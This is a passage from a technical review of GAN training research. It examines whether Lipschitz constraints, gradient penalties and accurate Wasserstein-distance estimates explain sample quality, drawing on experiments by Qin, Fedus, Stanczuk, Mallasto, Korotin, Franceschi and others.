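Runs with similar $s$ have similar FIDs, except for the first pair. In that pair, the run with $k=0.25$ has much smaller gradients, so RMSProp's constant could explain the difference. The runs on digits show the same pattern. With $k=5$ and $\alpha=1$, $s=625$ and the FID is 144.28, while with $k=1$ and $\alpha=1{,}000$, $s=1{,}000$ and the FID is 148.97. The match cannot be exact because the biases have further to move when $k$ is large.

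Varying $K$ mostly changes the scale of the discriminator's output relative to the loss, not the shapes of the functions it can compute. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the value of $K$ doesn't matter in itself. It is weak evidence about smoothness, because every run used spectral normalisation and so kept any benefit from the functions that normalised networks tend to learn. Qin and colleagues call the effect on the loss the "dominating factor" of Lipschitz regularisation. Their data support this for the choice of $K$, but they did not test an unconstrained discriminator with a linear loss.

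The results are also a problem for the generalisation bound that predicted an effect of $K$. The limit on how fast the loss can change with the image is about 3 million at $k=50$ and $\alpha=10^{-9}$, and at most 1 at $k=1$. The bound should be far weaker in the first case, but the FIDs are 7.05 and 6.11 respectively. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales its finite-sample error by the same factor but leaves the generated images unchanged, so a bound in the loss's units cannot rank the settings in this sweep.

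### Gradient penalties with a non-Wasserstein loss

Gulrajani and colleagues derived their gradient penalty from a property of the ideal Wasserstein discriminator. If the penalty helps only because it improves the estimate of $W_1$, it should do little for a GAN with the non-saturating loss, which does not estimate $W_1$. Fedus and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to non-saturating GANs. One was Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty, which applies at points between real and generated images. The other, from a method called DRAGAN, penalises the slope only near real images.

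The first experiments used data on a line inside a higher-dimensional space, where the correct answer is known, and averaged results over 1,000 runs per setting. Without a penalty, the non-saturating GAN was the most sensitive to its settings, and both penalties made it more robust. The unpenalised GAN did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10, while the GAN with the interpolated penalty was more robust to many steps. This pattern is expected under the first premise, since a discriminator that trains longer gets closer to the ideal one.

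Fedus and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rates and input sizes for each method on three image data sets: coloured digits, CelebA and CIFAR-10. Some unpenalised runs had severe mode collapse. Each penalised version collapsed on only one of the three data sets, and the penalties raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10, both at the best settings and across all settings. The penalised non-saturating GANs performed about as well as the Wasserstein GAN with a penalty, although they took one discriminator step per generator step and the Wasserstein GAN took five. The Wasserstein GAN did worse with a single step.

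The penalty therefore helps outside the theory that motivated it, which suggests that the cause is smoothness, or something that comes with it, rather than the Wasserstein distance. The loss-shape account could also explain the result, since a smaller slope means a narrower range of scores. But Qin and colleagues measured that range and found that spectral normalisation narrows it far more than the gradient penalty does. If the penalty worked only by straightening the loss, it should improve samples less than spectral normalisation does.

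Lucic, Kurach and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Are GANs Created Equal?*, in 2018, and Kurach, Lucic and colleagues published another, *The GAN Landscape*, in 2019. *Generalization of GANs and overparameterized models under Lipschitz continuity* lists both among the studies in which Lipschitz constraints made GANs more stable and better at generalising. Both are now dated because their networks were small by current standards.

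### Removing the constraint altogether

*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi et al., 2025) reports runs with no constraint. Its loss is based on the Bayes error rate, the lowest error any classifier could achieve in telling real images from generated ones. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the discriminator's raw score $f$ to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is half the difference between the average values for real and generated images. The discriminator is trained to increase this difference and the generator to reduce it.

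If the discriminator can be any function, this loss measures half the total variation distance between the two distributions. The best discriminator then jumps between 0 and 1, much like the uninformative discriminator in the first premise. To prevent this, Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues add the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues to the raw score. After 20 passes through the data, FID was as follows.

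| Images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | above 300 | 44.2 |
| Faces | above 300 | 9.2 |
| Bedrooms | above 400 | 28.4 |

They also kept the loss fixed and changed the method of limiting the discriminator's slope, on CIFAR-10 with three random starts and 30 passes over the data. With no limit, training diverged at an FID of about 380. Weight clipping gave 96.4, spectral normalisation 51.2 and the gradient penalty 43.7. Combining spectral normalisation with a weaker gradient penalty gave 44.0. Clipping did worst of the methods that limited the slope, which is consistent with the criticisms of it. But the methods differ in how fast the discriminator trains as well as in what it can compute, so these results don't isolate the effect of restricting it.

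These runs are the clearest evidence that a discriminator can fail without a constraint and succeed with one. However, they do not separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of the loss's shape. The sigmoid is steepest at a raw score of 0 and flat at the extremes, so an unconstrained network can push its scores far enough from 0 that the generator's gradient disappears. The penalty prevents this by limiting the scores, but it also shapes the gradient between real and generated images.

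Whether the penalty was used mattered much more than how strong it was. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues tested weights $\lambda$ of 1, 5, 10 and 20 with both their own loss and the Wasserstein loss, again on CIFAR-10.

| Loss | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 44.3 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Wasserstein | 60.8 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

A weight of 1 allows much steeper slopes than a weight of 20. In the earlier example of two points 10 apart, the Wasserstein discriminator's slope would be 6 with a weight of 1 and 1.25 with a weight of 20. Yet FID changed by 1.5 for the Wasserstein loss and 3.1 for the other loss, while the two losses differed in FID by about 16.

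The two losses differ in scale, so the same penalty weight affects them differently, but this doesn't account for the gap in FID between them. Near a raw score of 0, the sigmoid has a slope of ¼ and the first loss has a further factor of ½, so its gradient is an eighth as strong as that of the Wasserstein loss. A penalty weight of 1 on the first loss is therefore comparable to a weight of 8 on the Wasserstein loss. The FIDs at those weights are 44.3 and about 60, respectively.

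That would make a curved loss better than a straight one, contradicting Qin and colleagues' account. But the Wasserstein baseline looks weak. Its FID was worse after 100 passes (68.5) than after 20, even though the later figure used 50,000 generated images instead of 10,000, which normally lowers FID. Qin and colleagues obtained 21.75 on the same data with the same loss and spectral normalisation. The networks and FID procedures differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a baseline that gets worse with training is a poor basis for ranking losses.

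### Where the discriminator has to be smooth

Comparing the zero-centred penalties can test where smoothness is needed, because R1 applies at real images and R2 at generated ones. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) compared R1 alone with R1 and R2 together on StackedMNIST. Each image in this data set combines three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 equally common types, and a classifier counts how many types a generator produces.

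They tested two losses. One was the classic GAN loss. The other was a relativistic loss, which depends on the difference between a generated image's score and the score of a real image paired with it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[\,g\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big],\qquad g(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The discriminator maximises this quantity and the generator minimises it. The classic loss only requires real and generated images to lie on different sides of one boundary, so a generator can lower it by moving all its samples just across that boundary. With the relativistic loss, each generated image has to match the real image it is compared with, which discourages the generator from leaving out part of the data.

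| Loss | Penalties | Types produced | KL divergence from the even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient at generated images exploded under both losses, and changing the penalty's weight between 0.1 and 100 did not help. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues link this to memorisation, which lets a powerful discriminator satisfy R1 at real images while its gradient still explodes at generated ones. The generator learns only from the gradient at generated images, so a restriction that does not limit the gradient there does not protect the generator's training.

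Their theory did not predict the failure. They prove that the relativistic GAN converges with either R1 or R2 when training starts near the solution, and that without a penalty it does not always converge. Real training starts far from the solution, where the convergence proof does not apply.

The same table shows a limit of the loss-shape account. When all scores are close to 0, $g(t)$ is approximately $-\log 2 + t/2$, and both losses reduce to half the difference in average score plus a constant. The two GANs would then be playing the same game and should cover about the same number of types. But the classic GAN covered 693 and the relativistic one 1,000, so the scores must have reached the curved part of the loss, where the relativistic loss worked better. Neither R1 nor R2 caps the discriminator's slope, so nothing forces the scores to stay where the loss is nearly linear. A GAN can therefore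 train well even when its scores reach the curved part of the loss.

R1 alone was enough to keep training stable on face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues removed the special features of StyleGAN2, kept R1 with the classic kind of loss, and got an FID of 12.46. Switching to the relativistic loss with both penalties lowered the FID to 11.65, and modernising the two networks then lowered it to 7.05, slightly better than the 7.52 of the full StyleGAN2 under the same training budget. Once training was stable, changing the networks improved FID much more than refining the loss and penalties did. Whether R1 suffices seems to depend on the data and the architecture, so its failure on StackedMNIST does not carry over to every GAN.

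### Smooth discriminators that still fail

The transformer GANs of Lin and colleagues show that smoothness at both real and generated images can also be insufficient. They use a relativistic loss with R1 and R2. To avoid the cost of differentiating twice, they estimate each penalty by comparing an image's score with the score of a slightly noisy copy:

$$\|\nabla D(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}_n\!\left[\frac{\big(D(x)-D(x+\epsilon n)\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right],\qquad \epsilon = 0.01$$

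where $n$ is random normal noise. They trained their smallest model for 20 passes through ImageNet and varied both the weight of the penalties and the weight of the transport loss, the term that discourages the generator from moving its random input further than necessary. The table gives the average FID of two runs.

| Penalty weight | Transport weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
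| 0.1 | 178.2 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 178.0 |
| 0.25 | 174.9 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 157.1 |
| 0.5 | 171.8 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Without the transport loss, training diverged at every penalty weight. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the generator's task, which only requires the generated images as a whole to match the real ones. Countless assignments of random inputs to images do that equally well, and the generator keeps drifting between them. No restriction on the discriminator determines which assignment the generator learns, so a smoother discriminator cannot fix this kind of instability.

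Where training works, the penalty has a modest effect. At transport weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the best penalty weight was 0.25. The other two penalty weights gave FIDs up to 19 points higher, but runs in that part of the table varied by as much as 11 points. The schedule of the transport loss had a larger effect. A constant transport weight gave an FID of 29.4 after 100 passes, while gradually reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.01 gave 8.51. Lin and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.25 for all their final models and did not need to retune it as the networks grew fivefold, which is at least consistent with its exact strength being unimportant.

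These experiments also used the penalties in every run, so the grid shows how much penalty works best, but not how the transport loss would perform without any penalty.

### Separating smoothness from the shape of the loss

Limiting the discriminator's slope changes the gradient at generated images. It also narrows the range of scores, and so determines which part of the loss curve is used. Each effect can be present or absent, which gives four combinations, and the experiments cover three of them.

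| | Scores in the nearly straight part of the loss | Scores spread over the curved part |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limited | FID 6.11 and 7.05 on faces, at $k=1$ and at $k=50$ with a rescaled loss (Qin and colleagues) | FID 184.06 on faces at $k=50$ (Qin and colleagues) |
| Slope not limited | no matched run | FID above 300 on faces (Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues) |

The top row supports the explanation based on the shape of the loss, since the discriminators in both cells can compute functions of the same shape, differing only in scale. The right-hand column gives little support to the smoothness explanation because both cells are failures. Two other results are the evidence for smoothness. Penalties helped the non-saturating GAN most when the discriminator trained longest, and R2 was needed at the generated images.

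The missing run would combine a nearly straight loss with a discriminator that has no limit on its slope. Rescaling the loss is not enough, because an unconstrained network can enlarge its weights until its scores reach the curved part of the loss again. Something has to limit the size of the scores without restricting how steeply they change. Fisher GAN does this by constraining the size of the discriminator's scores on real and generated images instead of its gradient. In 2017, Fedus and colleagues noted that the method could be combined with other losses and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried.

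A fair version of the test would train the same generator and discriminator with spectral normalisation and with a constraint on the scores alone, tune the learning rates separately for each constraint, and repeat both with 1, 5 and 100 discriminator steps per generator step. If sample quality depends on the shape of the loss, the two constraints should give similar FIDs throughout. If it depends on smoothness, the score-constrained discriminator should do worse as the number of steps grows, because it can come closer to a step function, which gives the generator no useful gradient.

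## Whether a closer fit to the Wasserstein distance gives better samples

Wasserstein GANs allow another kind of test, because in theory their discriminator should approximate the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. If this approximation is why they succeed, improving it should lead to better samples. But if they succeed because the discriminator is limited, a closer approximation may make the samples worse by removing part of the limit.

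Arjovsky and colleagues expected the quality of the approximation to matter. They trained the discriminator fairly well before each generator step, so they treated its loss as an estimate of $W_1$ up to a constant factor. In their plots for three architectures, the estimate tracked the visual quality of the samples. This doesn't establish that a closer fit to $W_1$ gives better samples, because a loss that measured something else could also track quality.

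### How far the estimate is from the true distance

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, compared the discriminator's estimate of the Wasserstein distance with the true value. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a discriminator with the gradient penalty to separate them, using ordinary batches of 64. They could compute the exact $W_1$ between the two finite sets by linear programming, and it was 41.21. The discriminator got 300,000 updates on the same two sets, whereas in normal training it rarely gets more than ten before the generator changes.

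A penalised discriminator can exceed a slope of 1, which inflates its score gap. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore divided the gap by the steepest slope they found at the penalised points. The slope may be steeper elsewhere, so this correction may not reduce the gap enough. The corrected estimate was still about ten times too small at every penalty weight they tried. Varying the batch size, learning rate and architecture did not bring it close to 41.21 either.

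However, both sets are real photographs from the same collection, so the $W_1$ between the distributions they represent is 0. The 41.21 arises because the samples are finite and the space is high-dimensional. A discriminator could reach it only by learning which photographs belong to which set. A discriminator that generalises should therefore give a low estimate, even though this underestimates the distance between the two sets.

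In their other experiment, they trained a complete Wasserstein GAN on a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, where 1,000 points are enough to measure $W_1$ well. At the end of training the true distance was 6.92 times the corrected loss, so the loss was a poor estimate of $W_1$ even in two dimensions.

### A discriminator that needs no slope limit

A more accurate estimate is possible without any Lipschitz constraint. For any function $f$, define its c-transform as

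$$f^c(y) = \min_x \big(\|x-y\| - f(x)\big)$$

Then $f(x)+f^c(y)$ never exceeds $\|x-y\|$, and one can write $W_1$ as

$$W_1(p_{real},p_{gen}) = \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}[f(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{gen}}[f^c(y)]$$

If $f$ has a slope of at most 1, then $f^c = -f$ and this is the usual formula. Choosing $x=y$ in the minimum gives $-f(y)$, and no other $x$ can give less, since $f(x)$ exceeds $f(y)$ by at most $\|x-y\|$. If $f$ is steeper, the transform corrects for the excess slope.

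Computing the minimum over all possible images is infeasible, so Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, took it over the current batch. If a batch contains one real image $x$ and one generated image $y$, the objective is then $f(x)+\|x-y\|-f(x)=\|x-y\|$, whatever $f$ is, so even an untrained discriminator gives the exact distance between the two batches. But that distance can differ greatly from the distance between the distributions they came from.

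Mallasto and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images, training each discriminator for 500 steps. The table gives the estimated distance between the two full sets.

| Method | Trained on all 512 images at once | Trained on batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 24.78 | 24.78 |
| c-transform | 24.77 | 24.16 |
| Gradient penalty | 11.10 | 3.59 |
| Weight clipping | 4.00 | 2.34 |

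The exact value differs from the 41.21 of Stanczuk and colleagues, probably because the two groups scaled pixel values differently. Five hundred steps is a short run for the gradient penalty, but it had not fully converged after 15,000 steps either. Pinetz, Soukup and Pock (2019), in *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models*, also found that their estimate with the gradient penalty had not converged after 30,000 steps on two batches of 500 images, and that its stability depended on the learning rate and the penalty weight.

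Mallasto and colleagues then trained generators on celebrity faces for 50,000 steps, with five discriminator steps per generator step. The c-transform followed the true distance between batches much more closely than the gradient penalty did, but it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of groups of faces. The gradient penalty produced the best faces. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with an architecture based on StyleGAN and got the same result. They also found that the loss with the gradient penalty did not fall as the samples improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had seen it fall with weight clipping.

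Other researchers have also found that greater accuracy does not always improve image quality. Schäfer and colleagues cite a 2019 generative model that used an optimal transport solver and came closer to the data in Wasserstein distance than a GAN with the gradient penalty, but produced worse images. *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (2021) reports that for the Wasserstein-2 distance, which uses squared distances, more accurate solvers did not necessarily generate better images.

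### Why blurry faces score better than real ones

A batch of blurry images can be closer to the data in Wasserstein distance than a batch of real photographs. Stanczuk and colleagues prepared three fixed batches of faces and measured the average $W_1$ from each to 100 random batches of real faces. The average was 47.91 for a batch that repeated the average face and 39.44 for a batch of cluster centres. It was higher for the batch of real faces than for either of these, so a perfect generator would on average have a higher loss than one that produced only the average face.

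The cause is the same as in the earlier Gaussian example, where a generator that always outputs the centre point scored better than a perfect one. Stanczuk and colleagues found that for standard Gaussian data this happens above about 15 dimensions. Pinetz and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, where blurry generated images were at a distance of 16 from the data, while two batches of real images were more than 20 apart.

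The cluster centres came from geometric k-medians, which chooses $k$ points to minimise the total distance from the images to their nearest points. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, of all distributions on $k$ points, the one on these centres, weighted by cluster size, has the smallest $W_1$ to the data set. Their proof covers only comparisons with the whole data set. Training compares random batches, and they left that case open.

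The gradient explains how a generator ends up there. When the c-transform is applied to generated images, it pulls each image $y$ with strength 1 straight towards the real image in the batch that achieves the minimum. The next batch has different real images, so the direction of the pull changes. The image comes to rest where these unit pulls cancel, which is the condition for a geometric median, and for faces that point is a blend.

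Larger batches would reduce the problem, but no practical batch size would solve it. Estimates suggest that image collections like CIFAR-10 and CelebA have about 20 intrinsic dimensions, meaning that about 20 numbers could describe the variation between their images. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore drew pairs of samples from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, with sizes from 10 to 10,000, and measured the distance between the samples in each pair. The true distance is 0 because both samples come from the same distribution. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that an error of 0.1 requires more than $10^{20}$ samples, and an error of 0.01 more than $10^{40}$. This matches the theoretical rate, $n^{-1/20}$, at which a tenfold reduction in error takes $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

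### Pixel distance as a measure of similarity

Stanczuk and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of $W_1$ would be the wrong objective, because $W_1$ adds up pixelwise distances, which are a poor guide to whether two images look alike. They found ImageNet photographs that were further in pixel distance from a slightly altered copy of themselves than from an unrelated picture. Schäfer and colleagues make the same point with three pairs of images. The pair with the largest pixel distance differs only by a tiny warp.

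An image of a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 64 pixels tall, on a black background shows how this favours blur. With pixel values of 1 and 0, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 128 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. Erasing it changes only 64 pixels, a distance of 8. Suppose the line appears equally often in each of three neighbouring columns in the real data, and a generator has to choose a single image. A sharp line in one of those columns is on average 7.5 away from the real images, while a grey smear across all three is 6.5 away from each of them.

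Two further experiments aimed to rule out other causes of the blur. The first dealt with sample size and used the Sinkhorn divergence, a modified Wasserstein distance with a setting $\varepsilon$ that encourages each image to share its mass among many partners. With $\varepsilon=100$, the divergence between two 500-point samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian was close to 0. But a GAN trained with the corresponding version of the c-transform still produced images like cluster centres. The second experiment removed the discriminator and trained the generator on the exact Sinkhorn divergence between batches, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 100. The faces were again blurry and too similar.

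These experiments narrow down the causes but don't isolate pixel distance. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the divergence is nearly $W_1$ and has the same problem with small batches. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the divergence approaches a kernel distance, so the experiment no longer tests $W_1$. Pixel distance is a plausible cause because all the runs used it, but no run combined an accurate $W_1$ with enough data.

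Pinetz and colleagues have more direct evidence that the choice of distance affects the images. They trained a small generator on 1,000 handwritten digits without a discriminator and changed only the formula for the distance between two images. Euclidean distance gave recognisable digits with blurry transitions between them. The sum of absolute pixel differences gave sharper images, some of which were not digits. A distance based on structural similarity, a measure designed to agree better with human vision, gave realistic digits but left some out.

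However, a better distance alone may not be enough. On CIFAR-10, Pinetz and colleagues also tried solvers that compared batches of 200 images using features from an adversarially trained network instead of raw pixels. The best of these reached an Inception Score of 4.69, against 6.68 for a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty. They credit an earlier method of this type with state-of-the-art results, given enough computing power. This suggests that accurate transport can work with a suitable distance and batch size, and that the blurry faces are not evidence against accuracy itself.

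### Whether the gradient points the right way

The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient, not from the value of the loss. A discriminator could therefore estimate the distance poorly and still push generated images in the direction that reduces $W_1$. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) tested this by building pairs of distributions for which they knew the correct gradient.

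They started from a function of slope 1 made of cones:

$$u(x) = \min_n \big(\|x-a_n\| + b_n\big)$$

with randomly chosen centres $a_n$ and heights $b_n$. From almost every image there is a straight line, leading to the centre of a cone, along which $u$ falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance. They moved each image some way along its line to get the second distribution. No other plan can be cheaper. Since the slope of $u$ never exceeds 1, every plan costs at least the gap in the average of $u$, and this plan costs exactly that. So $u$ is an ideal discriminator, and its gradient is the correct one.

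The images were samples from GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with a little noise added. Cosine similarity measures how well a discriminator's gradient agrees with the correct direction. It is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 cone | CIFAR-10, 16 cones | Faces, 1 cone | Faces, 16 cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
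| Spectral normalisation | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Weight clipping | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| c-transform on batches | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Exact transport between batches | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The gradient penalty got the direction nearly right, but its distance estimates were far too high. Most of that error is in the scale. For two points a distance $t$ apart, the penalised discriminator's best slope is $1+t/2\lambda$, so its scores at the two points should differ by $t(1+t/2\lambda)$. With the penalty weight $\lambda=10$ that Korotin and colleagues used, this formula comes close to their results.

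| Benchmark | True $W_1$ | Estimate with the gradient penalty | $t(1+t/20)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.66 | 66.25 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.16 | 36.5 |
| Faces, 1 cone | 58.24 | 212.07 | 227.8 |
| Faces, 16 cones | 29.78 | 64.38 | 74.1 |

A scale error does little harm in training because optimisers such as RMSProp largely cancel it. By this standard, the gradient penalty works reasonably well for reducing $W_1$ but is bad at estimating its value.

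The c-transform fits the distance between batches best, but its gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient of the distance between the full distributions. The method that produced better faces also had the more accurate gradient. So the blurry faces from the c-transform show that a close fit to the *batch* distance gives bad samples, but not that following the gradient of the true $W_1$ would.

The results for spectral normalisation make it hard to credit the accurate gradient with the good samples, though. Its cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 was about 0.35, yet Pinetz and colleagues got an FID of 40.9 there with a Wasserstein GAN that used it, and they quote 40.1 for one with the gradient penalty. The two discriminators differ greatly in how well they follow $W_1$, but they led to samples of about the same quality.

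The benchmark also has limits. Korotin and colleagues didn't test any of the methods inside a GAN, and they doubt whether pairs built from cones represent real training well. Accuracy falls as cones are added and the ideal discriminator gets more complicated. On artificial data in 128 dimensions, the gradient penalty's cosine similarity was 0.92 with 4 cones but 0.56 with 256. For real photographs and a half-trained generator, the ideal discriminator may be more complicated still.

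### Which limit on the discriminator helps

If these GANs work for some reason other than the Wasserstein distance, a Lipschitz constraint should help other GANs too. Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on the mixture of eight Gaussians, using a fully connected discriminator whose architecture, from Anil and colleagues, guarantees a slope of at most 1. With the Wasserstein loss, this discriminator did better than an ordinary network with the gradient penalty. With the non-saturating loss, which has no theoretical connection to $W_1$, it did better than an ordinary network without a constraint, given the same settings and computing time.

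That agrees with the larger experiments by Fedus and colleagues, but it is a small two-dimensional test judged from plots of samples. A slope limit also keeps the scores close together, so the test can't separate the effects of smoothness from those of the loss's shape. The Wasserstein half counts slightly against the paper's title, because Anil and colleagues had designed these networks to estimate $W_1$ more accurately, and here the better-designed network gave better samples. Euclidean distance is a sensible measure of similarity in the plane, so this result fits the diagnosis that pixel distance is the problem with images.

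Stanczuk and colleagues go further and attribute good samples to the poor approximation itself. But in the experiments of Mallasto and colleagues, weight clipping estimated the distance even worse than the gradient penalty did, and its generator had not produced any meaningful faces by the end of training. A poor fit to $W_1$ may be compatible with good samples, but it isn't enough to produce them.

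The evidence refutes the claim that Wasserstein GANs succeed because their loss accurately estimates $W_1$. It is consistent with the view that a limited discriminator gives the generator a better target, but it doesn't show which limit is responsible. A discriminator with the gradient penalty falls short of the ideal one because it has a particular architecture, trains for few steps, and satisfies its slope limit only approximately. Two experiments changed one factor at a time but give little evidence about its effect on samples. Stanczuk and colleagues varied only the penalty weight, but they used fixed sets of images and no generator. Mallasto and colleagues repeated their training on faces with a fully connected discriminator instead of a convolutional one, and kept the same kind of generator. The distance estimates with the gradient penalty fluctuated much more, but the team did not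 score the samples.

Schäfer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the slope limit explains the good samples. A Lipschitz constraint requires similar images to get similar scores, and the usual constraints measure similarity by the same pixel distance that makes $W_1$ a poor objective. A discriminator that made full use of its slope limit would compute $W_1$. If the scores reflect visual similarity better than pixel distance does, the slope limit cannot be the only reason. Stanczuk and colleagues noticed that methods with an accurate batch distance performed about the same with fully connected and convolutional networks. But the choice between those networks mattered a great deal when Huang and colleagues trained 100 adjustable images against discriminators with a gradient penalty. This suggests that the architecture has little effect on the result when the batch distance is accurate.

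## What the architecture of the two networks contributes

A discriminator may miss a flaw in the generated images because it cannot express a function that detects it, or because training finds that function late or never. A bigger network can express more functions, but size alone does not determine the order in which training finds them. That order depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to find some functions before others that fit the data equally well.

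### Two scores that fit the same data

Suppose again that the images show a white vertical line on black. The only real image has its line in column 3, and the generator so far produces only blank images. One discriminator scores an image by the brightness of column 3. Another uses half the sum of the squared jumps in brightness from each column to the next. Both give the real image 1 and the blank image 0, so any loss computed from these scores is the same for both. But the two discriminators can give other images different scores.

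| Image | Brightness of column 3 | Jumps between columns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp line in column 3 (real) | 1 | 1 |
| Blank (generated) | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp line shifted to column 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Line smeared evenly over columns 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The brightness score ranks the smear above the shifted line, while the jump score ranks the shifted line higher, as most people would. A large enough fully connected or convolutional network could compute both scores. But a single fully connected layer trained from zero weights on the Wasserstein loss computes the brightness score after one step, because that step moves the weights along the difference between the average real image and the average generated image. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every column, so what it learns at column 3 also applies at column 4. This is why Huang and colleagues expected convolutional discriminators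 to tolerate small deformations and still detect blur.

### The discriminator as a kernel

Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, built a theory of GANs around this effect. Suppose a small training step raises the discriminator's score $f$ at one image $y$. Since all images share the same weights, the step also changes the score at every other image $x$, in proportion to

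$$k(x,y) = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(y)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights. This function is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how far a lesson about one image carries over to another. Normally it changes as the network trains. Franceschi and colleagues assume that the hidden layers are infinitely wide, in which case the kernel stays constant and depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. They also assume a finite training set and infinitely small training steps. With the Wasserstein loss and no Lipschitz constraint, the score after training for a time $t$ is then

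$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + t\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim real}[k(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim gen}[k(x,y)]\Big)$$

with both averages over training images. The formula gives a score to every possible image. For standard architectures with smooth activations the score has a gradient everywhere, and for ReLU networks with bias terms almost everywhere.

An example with two points on a line shows how much the kernel matters. The real point is at 0, the generated point is at a distance $r$, and training starts from $f_0=0$. With the common Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the pull on the generated point towards 0 is $r e^{-r^2/2}$ per unit of training time. The second kernel comes from a network with one wide layer of ReLU units that face both ways, with thresholds spread evenly between −20 and 20. If only the output weights are trained, the pull is proportional to $r(40-r/2)$.

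| Distance $r$ | Pull with the Gaussian kernel | Pull with the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 0.000000000000000000002 | 350 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only their trends can be compared. The Gaussian pull vanishes at large distances, while the ReLU pull grows with distance, even though nothing limits the network's slope.

This is missing from the usual analysis for two reasons. The analysis allows the discriminator to be any function, which leaves its slope undetermined, and it doesn't account for alternating training. Suppose a least-squares discriminator, trained to the end, scores the real point 1 and the generated point −1. If the generated point moves slightly and the discriminator retrains, the loss is the same as before, so under the usual analysis the generator gets no gradient. But a generator step holds the discriminator fixed and uses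 its slope at the generated point, which for a neural network is usually not zero. Franceschi and colleagues therefore attribute the missing gradients to a fault in the analysis and reject the claim that GANs need a Lipschitz constraint to get useful gradients.

They also work out what the generator minimises under the Wasserstein loss without a constraint. If the discriminator restarts from zero before each generator step and the generated points move independently, the generator lowers the squared kernel distance between generated and real data, with the neural tangent kernel as the kernel. Estimating a kernel distance to within $\varepsilon$ takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ images, so the second premise holds here for a network of unlimited width. But generic kernels had worked badly for images, so good samples would have to depend on the particular kernel that an architecture provides.

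With the least-squares loss, the theory also predicts what the discriminator learns first. The remaining error on the training images is a sum of patterns, each with a number $\lambda$ for how strongly the kernel responds to it. After training time $t$, a fraction $e^{-4t\lambda}$ of each pattern remains. At $t=1$, 1.8% of a pattern with $\lambda=1$ remains, but 96% of a pattern with $\lambda=0.01$. The network has the capacity to fit both patterns, but the second takes 100 times as long to shrink as far.

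If the discriminator starts at zero and trains forever, it converges to the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit every training image. Its gradients stay bounded, which may explain how BigGAN's discriminator could memorise ImageNet and still guide its generator.

In simplified experiments, Franceschi and colleagues moved a set of points directly along the discriminator's gradient, with no generator network, towards eight Gaussian clusters. With the Wasserstein-type loss, an infinitely wide ReLU discriminator with bias terms matched the target perfectly. ReLU discriminators without bias terms and the Gaussian kernel did worse. Finite networks behaved similarly but gave clearly poorer matches. Franceschi and colleagues report similar results on other data, including handwritten digits and celebrity faces. Their conclusions also assume a fixed kernel, whereas real discriminators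 learn new features as they train.

### The generator has a kernel too

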